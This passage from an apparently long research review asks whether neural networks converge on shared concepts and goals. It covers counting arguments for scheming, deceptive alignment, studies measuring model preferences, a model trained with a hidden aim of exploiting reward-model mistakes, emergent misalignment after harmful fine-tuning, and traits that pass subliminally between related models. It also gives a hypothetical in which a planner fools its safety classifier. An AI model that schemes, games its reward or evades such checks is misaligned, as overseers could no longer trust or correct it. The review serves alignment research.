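Here n is the largest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle, and δ measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. This limit falls as n grows, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Richens and colleagues also found that they could recover a good model in a simulated environment with 20 states even when the agent failed completely at some goals.

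The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. Agents can also remain ignorant of rare events. The original proof assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions, though the model recovered from an agent that acts at random is less accurate. It also showed that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough.

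This is good evidence that very general agents in the same environment must have much of the same knowledge. It is weaker evidence for the kind of convergence that CKA measures, because the theorem concerns what someone could work out from an agent's choices, and two agents could encode the same probabilities but arrange them differently. Richens and colleagues also note that the theorem does not show how an agent uses its model.

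The theorem gives less support to the separation of knowledge from goals, since it assumes agents that take a goal as an input and can pursue many different ones. It doesn't show that a system trained towards a single aim would keep a world model usable for any other. The world model also doesn't reveal an agent's goal. Richens and colleagues point out that inferring a goal from behaviour generally requires observing the agent in several environments, even when the observer knows exactly how each environment works. For example, one set of training options cannot distinguish H from R.

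### Goals may not be a separate part

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject "goal realism", the view that a goal is a separate part of a system. They instead hold a view called goal reductionism, in which a system learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people describe the pattern as a goal when that is a useful summary. On this view, nothing inside the system has to correspond to the summary.

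One argument against expecting training to produce a separate slot for goals is practical. A system that can pursue any goal has to keep information irrelevant to its current goal and forgo shortcuts that work only for that goal. Networks trained end to end on a task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts. This argument is close to Shah's objection to retargeting, and Stockfish is a good example of the tradeoff.

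Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit internal goal need not describe what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes several operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the planner considers more plans, it will find ones that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than start blackmailing the hospital to prevent lawsuits. Its behaviour depends on both the plans the language model proposes and how the classifier scores them.

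The example of H and R survives much of this criticism. Belrose and Pope accept that two systems with different goals must behave differently in some possible situation, as H and R do. A reductionist can describe H and R as having different habits of choice built on the same features. The disagreement is over whether there is a long list of possible goals, independent of behaviour, from which training picks one. Belrose and Pope think the question for developers is whether a system behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. That is a reasonable standard when those situations resemble training, but it gives little reassurance about a powerful system that first faces a choice like the one between (0.9, 0.2) and (0.3, 1.0) when mistakes would be harmful.

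### Objectives choose the features

Networks may also have different features because they were built to do different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. Agent H has no use for approval and could drop that feature, while R could drop help. The two features have the same values on the training options, so comparing the agents there would still give a CKA of 1. On options where help and approval varied independently, the CKA would fall to about 0.

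If a system's goals shape its features, a similarity score would detect a difference in goals, provided that the researcher tested unusual inputs. Ciernik and colleagues' comparison of vision models suggests that objectives shape features to some extent. But a system that performs many tasks has to keep features that serve goals other than its current one. A language model, for example, has to predict what people with opposite aims will write, so it needs concepts for all of those aims. The more general a system is, the less its concepts should reveal about its goal.

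### Good goals might be easy to learn

Shared concepts could still make some goals easier to learn. If a network has already learned what people value by predicting text, later training might only have to connect its behaviour to that concept. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth calls this outcome plausible and gives it a probability of about 10 per cent.

The probability isn't higher partly because the network would also have neighbouring concepts, such as what people say they value or what they will approve of. A concept of human approval makes approval easier to learn as a goal, just as a concept of human values makes a good goal easier to learn. Developers usually train on people's judgements, and wherever those judgements are mistaken, the concept of approval fits the training signal better than the concept of help. In the example, if raters sometimes reward (0.3, 1.0) over (0.9, 0.2),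 training pushes H towards R.

The order in which a system learns things may matter more than which concepts it ends up with. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton assumes that developers will first pretrain a model to predict data and then train it to follow directions within ethical limits, as they already do with language models. He argues that to deceive its developers, the model would need, among other things, goals about the outside world, long-term goals and a concept of the training objective. If the model learns this concept first, training can direct its behaviour towards the objective before any rival long-term goal forms.

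Hubinger agrees that a model probably learns about the world before it has an accurate goal, but draws the opposite conclusion. If a model understands its training objective better than its current goal reflects, it will improve quickly if training can get it to use that understanding. A goal that points precisely at the objective would do this, but finding one may take many small corrections. Extending the model's existing rough goals into long-term ones may be quicker, because a model that wants gold coins forever has an immediate reason to use everything it knows about what training rewards.

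### Counting world models and goals

Carlsmith's counting argument relies on the claim that schemers have many more possible goals than non-schemers. If each successful network combines one world model with one goal, the number of solutions is the number of world models multiplied by the number of goals. Representational convergence would then reduce the number of world models but not the number of goals.

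Evidence of convergence does not seem to weaken the argument that scheming is likely because possible schemers outnumber non-schemers. Suppose 1,000 world models work well enough, and each could be combined with a million scheming goals or 100 others. That makes a billion schemers and 100,000 non-schemers, or 10,000 to 1. If perfect convergence left a single world model, there would be a million schemers and 100 non-schemers. The ratio is the same because the number of world models cancels out.

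A shared world model can reduce schemers' advantage in another way. Hubinger measures simplicity in bits, where each extra bit needed to specify a solution halves its probability. A schemer's goal can be very simple, while a complicated training objective might take thousands of bits to write out in full. But if the world model contains a million concepts and the objective is one of them, about 20 bits are enough to point to it, since 2²⁰ is just over a million.

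Carlsmith also considers goals that point to concepts a model already has, and thinks the simplicity advantage of schemers is quite small. He finds the counting argument more persuasive. Hubinger would reply that a pointer to exactly the right thing may need many more bits, whereas a schemer doesn't have to store what training rewards because it can work that out while running. Hubinger guesses that schemers have the advantage overall but doesn't know by how much. He thinks a gap of 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1, might be manageable, while a gap of 10,000 bits might require developers to rethink how they train models.

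Any such count needs a rule for how much weight each goal gets. Belrose and Pope argue that treating all goals as equally likely is a mistake, and offer a parallel argument that reaches a false conclusion. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers elsewhere, so a simple count predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but it did not.

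Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that a sensible count gives more weight to simple functions, because more settings of a network's parameters produce them. With that weighting, the argument predicts that networks will generalise, and it can still favour schemers. Byrnes sees counting goals and measuring simplicity as two versions of the same argument, because many goals can complete a short specification that leaves the goal open. This answers the parallel about addition, but the conclusion then depends on how the goals are weighted.

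How strongly a network represents each feature can affect which goal it is likely to learn, even when it doesn't determine the goal. Suppose an agent scores each option as p × help + q × approval and passes training if p + q is above zero. If all directions of (p, q) that pass are equally likely, about 45 per cent of these agents choose an option with (help, approval) values of (0.9, 0.2) over one with (0.3, 1.0). Now suppose the network represents help ten times as strongly, as (10 × help, approval), and all directions of the readout weights that pass training are equally likely. The share choosing the more helpful option rises to about 93 per cent, although both networks contain the same information.

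### What could reduce the number of goals

Training on more varied situations rules out some goals. Rewarding the helpful choice in one example where help and approval conflict eliminates R and every other readout that prefers approval in that case. Enough examples would leave only readouts close to H. This works for systems that, like H and R, do not plan around their training. But a schemer that understands the examples would pass all of them, because passing serves its long-term goal.

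The number of possible schemers can shrink only if training favours some solutions over others that behave the same. Hubinger expects schemers to need a little more computation than honest models, since they have to work out why behaving well serves their own goal. A penalty on computation would therefore disfavour them, but he doubts it would help much because it also tends to make models generalise badly. Belrose and Pope argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle sign that it could get away with misbehaving.

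Convergence does bear indirectly on the counting argument. The 2026 post *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives a general form of the argument that applies only if there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Separate training runs often end with similar features when they could have ended with very different ones, which shows that training is far from a random draw among solutions that score well. The same biases in training might also narrow the range of goals. But the convergence results don't show which goals those biases would favour, and on Hubinger's account they would favour the wrong ones.

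### Whether the product is the right model

The multiplication assumes that any successful world model can be combined with any goal. It fails if some goals need features that only certain networks have, or if a network's skills are tuned to its goal, as Stockfish's are to winning at chess. Belrose has explained that the attack on goal realism was a fallback for readers who still accept some form of reasoning from equal likelihood. If goals are only descriptions of behaviour, there is no separate second number to multiply by.

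If a goal were spread through tendencies in every layer of a network, convergence would be more relevant to goals, but showing that two networks share a goal would take more evidence. The networks could have the same closest neighbours for every input and still differ in those tendencies. Researchers would also have to show that the networks' later computations and choices match, including on inputs unlike the training data.

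The two pictures make different predictions about changing a system's goal. If the goal is a pointer, further training should be able to change it with small, local edits that leave the system's concepts and most of its skills intact. If the goal is spread across many specialised habits, changing it should alter much of the network or leave the system worse at pursuing the new goal than it was at pursuing the old one. Most real systems probably lie between the two, with concepts that are useful for many goals and skills that suit only some of them.

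## Evidence on whether goals and values converge

If a goal is a pointer into a shared world model, two networks could have nearly the same concepts but different goals. Measuring how often this happens is hard because nobody has a reliable way to read a goal from a network's activations. Most researchers have instead asked language models what they prefer and compared the answers.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

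The best-known evidence for convergence comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models, all chat assistants, and asked which outcome the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times per order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

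They summarised the choices with a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the mean for x is 1 higher than the mean for the other outcome and both variances are 1, the language model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked only about the pairs likely to be most informative. They then checked whether the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit.

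The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. More capable models also gave fewer circular answers, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples were circular. Linear probes on the hidden layers also predicted the utilities, and were more accurate in larger models.

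Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's fitted utilities as a vector and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of models. More capable models had more similar utilities, a trend the researchers call utility convergence. They conjecture that overlapping pretraining data cause it, and that evaluative representations may converge with scale as descriptive ones do. But all 23 models had also gone through post-training, in which developers reward much the same helpful and inoffensive behaviour, so the experiment can't separate the effect of post-training from that of overlapping pretraining data.

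### Growing consistency can look like convergence

Noise in a model's answers hides its agreement with other models. Define the reliability R of a model's utilities as the correlation between two separate measurements of them. If the errors in two models are independent, the correlation between the models' measured utilities is

observed similarity = true similarity × √(R₁ × R₂)

Two models with a true similarity of 0.9 would score 0.45 if both had a reliability of 0.5, and 0.86 if both had 0.95. The same holds for cosine similarity when each model's utilities average zero. A series of models could therefore seem to converge even if their values were equally similar all along, because the later ones answered more consistently. The fall in circular answers shows that consistency rose with capability in these models.

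Mazeika and colleagues tested the stability of the utilities by translating the questions into other languages, introducing typing errors, rewording the question, relabelling the options and placing the question after long software logs. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. But they ran these tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and noise matters most in the weakest models. Measuring reliability for all 23 models would make it possible to correct for noise by dividing each observed similarity by √(R₁ × R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two models being compared. The measurements would have to use different wordings, because a weak model might always give one answer to one phrasing and the opposite answer to another.

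Noise is unlikely to explain the whole trend. Independent errors don't make unrelated utilities look alike, so the high similarity among the strongest models reflects real agreement in their answers. A later study, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026), compared the preferences of 20 models and found that weaker models tended to agree more with other weaker models, and stronger models with other stronger ones. Noise alone would not produce this pattern. If weak and strong models had the same underlying preferences, the formula predicts that two weak models would agree less with each other than either would with a strong one.

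The correlation between two models' utilities also depends on which outcomes they are asked to compare. Almost any system that understands the descriptions will rank a kayak above an asteroid strike. Suppose that 90 per cent of the variance in utility lies between broad categories, such as gifts and disasters. Two models that agreed on the category averages but had unrelated preferences within each category would still have utilities with a correlation of 0.9.

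### Preferences that change with the question

Forcing a model to choose can create a ranking that it would not otherwise express. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) later asked the same model to compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose that answer in every comparison.

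Mazeika and colleagues partly address the concern that forced choices exaggerate weak preferences. They found that when a model has no strong preference, it often picks the same letter whichever outcome that letter stands for. Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, and it made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices. Their method can therefore detect indifference when it takes this form. But GPT-4o still produced an uneven ranking of countries when it had no neutral option, even though Khan and colleagues also asked about each pair in both orders. Models trained on similar text may share such weak preferences, which would raise their measured similarity without affecting their other behavior. This concern is strongest for close comparisons, since a neutral option would probably not remove a preference for curing Alzheimer's disease over nuclear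 war.

The task a model is performing also changes its preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between 50 outcomes with no context, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of outcomes was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, but on average 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome a model would trade for another, varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

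Rankings of human lives in different regions, where a shared goal would matter most, changed a great deal between settings, while rankings of world events such as nuclear war hardly changed. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings. Any measure of how similar two models' values are will therefore depend partly on the setting.

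### Newer models and real tasks

The finding that a utility function describes a model's choices has held up in newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and topic. But when they tried to use these preferences to motivate the models to do better work, they found no reliable effect.

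Wang and colleagues made the choices more consequential by having each model carry out the option it picked, either answering one of two questions or beginning one of two professional tasks. As in the earlier work, more capable models made fewer circular choices between questions. The same trend on the professional tasks was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed.

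In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested models' advice on everyday dilemmas. They turned 3,000 Reddit posts into multiple-choice questions in which each answer was an action expressing one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence. They gave the questions to ten models, five American and five Chinese, and counted how often each model chose each value. The table compares the results of the two studies.

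| What the models chose between | Basis of the comparison | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to everyday dilemmas | Ten broad values | 0.99–1.00 for every pair |
| Questions to answer | Ten kinds of question | 0.79 (median pair) |
| Questions to answer | Single questions | 0.63 (median pair) |
| Professional tasks | Nine industries | 0.53 (median pair) |
| Professional tasks | Single tasks | 0.46 (median pair) |

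Agreement falls as the comparison gets finer, much as it does for representations of pictures and text. Part of the fall is noise, because the score for a single question rests on only nine choices, compared with 180 for a kind of question. But each industry's score rests on 160 choices, so noise can't explain why agreement is lower for industries than for kinds of question. Models seem to agree less about which work they prefer than about which questions they prefer. For some pairs of models, preferences over professional tasks were uncorrelated or slightly negatively correlated.

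The near-perfect agreement on values is less striking than it looks. Correlations between human participants in the same study ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, but each person answered only about 107 scenarios, while most models answered 75,000 prompts. Sampling error therefore lowered the human correlations much more, which exaggerates how uniform the models are compared with people. When Huang and colleagues averaged over all the people, the result correlated at 0.99 with the models' average. The models may simply have learned which kinds of advice most people find sensible.

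Agreement on stated values is also weak evidence of agreement in conduct. Huang and colleagues found that the models' answers to a standard values questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values they chose in the dilemmas, compared with 0.41 for people. Wang and colleagues found a similar split when they let 20 models do whatever they liked. When asked to write, the models produced very similar essays, 84 per cent of which had a contemplative tone. When given a computer and web access, they chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

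### One pretrained model, different aims

Comparing models from different developers can't separate the effect of shared concepts from that of similar post-training. A cleaner test is to post-train copies of one pretrained model in different ways. The copies begin with identical representations, so later differences in behaviour must come from post-training.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant with Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built from the same pretrained weights. The paper tests both on 248 scenarios in which breaking a moral rule would bring some advantage. In one, a hospital will receive a bonus if its average emergency wait is under 30 minutes, but the true figure is 38. The model first acts as the employee entering the number. In a separate conversation, it reads about the employee and judges which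 entry would be right.

Under pressure, Meta's assistant took options that it had judged to be wrong. The test detected no such gap between judgement and action in Tulu 3. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that pretraining does not determine whether a model acts on its own moral judgement. Earlier work by the same author suggested that a model forms a broad understanding of morality during pretraining, and that post-training adds a narrow control that uses only part of it. On this account, the two assistants are somewhat like agents H and R, which share concepts but have different readouts. But the comparison covers only behaviour, so it leaves open how far the two recipes also changed the concepts.

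In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden aim. They first trained it on invented documents describing mistakes in reward models, the systems that score an assistant's answers during training. One document claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these mistakes. It also exploited others that it had only read about, so it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. This is close to agent R's preference for recorded approval.

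Four teams, none of which knew the aim, then investigated the model. Three discovered it, with methods including sparse autoencoders, tricking the model into revealing the aim, and searching the training data. The fourth team failed; it could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data. To acquire its aim, the model needed facts about reward models, which another assistant could know equally well, and a disposition to act on them, but no unusual concepts. Whole-layer similarity scores would be a poor way to find such a disposition, because a change along a weak direction can leave CKA near 1, as it did for networks C and E.

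### Shared directions for misbehaviour

Training on a narrow task can sometimes change a model's behaviour well beyond that task. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that chat models fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the training data explained that the same code was for a security course.

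In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of one chat model on different kinds of harmful advice. To find what had changed inside each copy, they subtracted its average activations during good answers from those during bad ones. The resulting directions were similar across copies, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Removing the direction found in one copy also reduced misbehaviour in copies trained on other data.

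Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether this holds for training data in other formats. They compared fine-tuned copies of two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B. One dataset taught unpopular tastes in art and music, and another contained the bad medical advice rewritten as computer code without changing its content.

| Base model | Training data for the two copies | Average cosine similarity |
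|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |

The directions were similar when the training datasets shared a conversational format, and much less similar when one dataset was code. The Olmo copy trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code copy raised it to 15.28 per cent.

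The agreement that remains probably comes from the copies' common origin. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had the model process the same replies twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the speaker was described as careful. The differences in activation occupied much the same few directions whether the topic was medicine, finance, sport or code. Removing these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. However, removing the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful task. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

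Three harmful fine-tunes of this model changed its activations in nearly the same direction, with an average similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes. Because all three started from the same network and adjusted its existing structure, their agreement is much weaker evidence about what separately pretrained networks share. Testing separately pretrained networks would require a connector, as in stitching, to translate a direction from one into the other.

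There is some evidence that separately pretrained models generalise from harmful data in a similar way. Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models from three developers on harmful data, in twelve combinations of model and dataset. They measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the model's activations before fine-tuning. In all twelve combinations, the fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions that lay closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that share this pattern could still behave differently if they place the same question at different distances.

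### Traits that pass only between related models

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows the importance of a common origin most clearly. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not plain numbers and used the rest to fine-tune a "student", a copy of the model that the teacher had started from. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Misalignment passed through number lists in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

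Traits generally did not pass between models with different starting weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, but they reportedly began from the same weights.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both begin with weights θ, and training moves the teacher to θ + Δ, where Δ is small. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ, where J records how much each output responds to each weight at θ. The student now takes a step of gradient descent to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. For squared error, that step is αJᵀJΔ, where α is the step size. Its dot product with the teacher's own change is

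Δ · αJᵀJΔ = α‖JΔ‖²

If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small training step to imitate the teacher on any inputs, even lists of numbers, can't move the student's weights against the teacher's own weight change, and usually moves them partly in the same direction. This is because the dot product of the two changes is never negative. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because the Jacobian of its outputs with respect to its weights is then different.

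A model with two weights, a and b, shows how a student trained to match a teacher's outputs can either pick up the teacher's preference or move away from it. Both weights start at 0. The model's liking for owls is b, and its output on number tasks is a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises b to 1, which also raises its output on number tasks to 1. A student with the same design matches that output by raising both weights to 0.5, so it acquires half the teacher's liking for owls without any data about birds. A second student represents a separate training run, and its output on number tasks is a − b. It matches the teacher's output by moving a to 0.5 and b to −0.5, so its liking for owls falls.

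These results show a limit to how deeply separate runs converge. Two networks may represent the same things as similar but store their knowledge so differently that the same small amount of training has different side effects in each. The failure to pass on a trait is evidence that similar representations are not enough to transfer a preference from one network to another through unrelated data. It isn't evidence against shared concepts, since networks A and B have a CKA of 1 but no neuron in common. For developers, the practical risk is greatest when one model generates training data for another with the same ancestor.

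### Looking for a goal inside a small agent

It is hard to separate a language model's goals from everything else it has learned to say. A smaller agent allows a more direct test of whether goals occupy a part of the network that researchers can find and change. The blog post *Searching for Goals* describes one such test, inspired by Wentworth's proposal to retarget a system's search. The agent was a Transformer with about 5 million weights, trained to play Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. It earned rewards for achievements such as gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters.

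The researchers first trained linear probes to predict what the agent was trying to do from its activations. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the raw game state, because the best next step is usually obvious from that state. The probes therefore gave no evidence that the activations encoded a separate goal. Shifting the activations along the directions the probes had found did not change what the agent pursued.

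Changing the weights worked better. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and then moved the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to perform as well as the fine-tuned copy on the new reward.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that a goal is a small, separate part of a network, because the fine-tuning heavily penalized changes to the weights, which encourages training to concentrate its changes in a few places. The researchers also doubt that they redirected any planning. They think the transplanted weights strengthened the agent's existing reflexes, such as attacking a nearby cow. Different goals seemed to depend on their own sets of weights, with no common slot where any goal could be inserted.

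Other agents may be organised differently. *Searching for Goals* cites a 2023 study by Mini and colleagues in which changing one internal feature of a maze-solving agent did alter what it pursued. That feature was only imperfectly related to the real goal, much as approval is only imperfectly related to help in the case of agent R. The Craftax researchers also think language models might be easier to redirect, because pretraining on large amounts of text may already have taught them about almost any goal a developer would choose.
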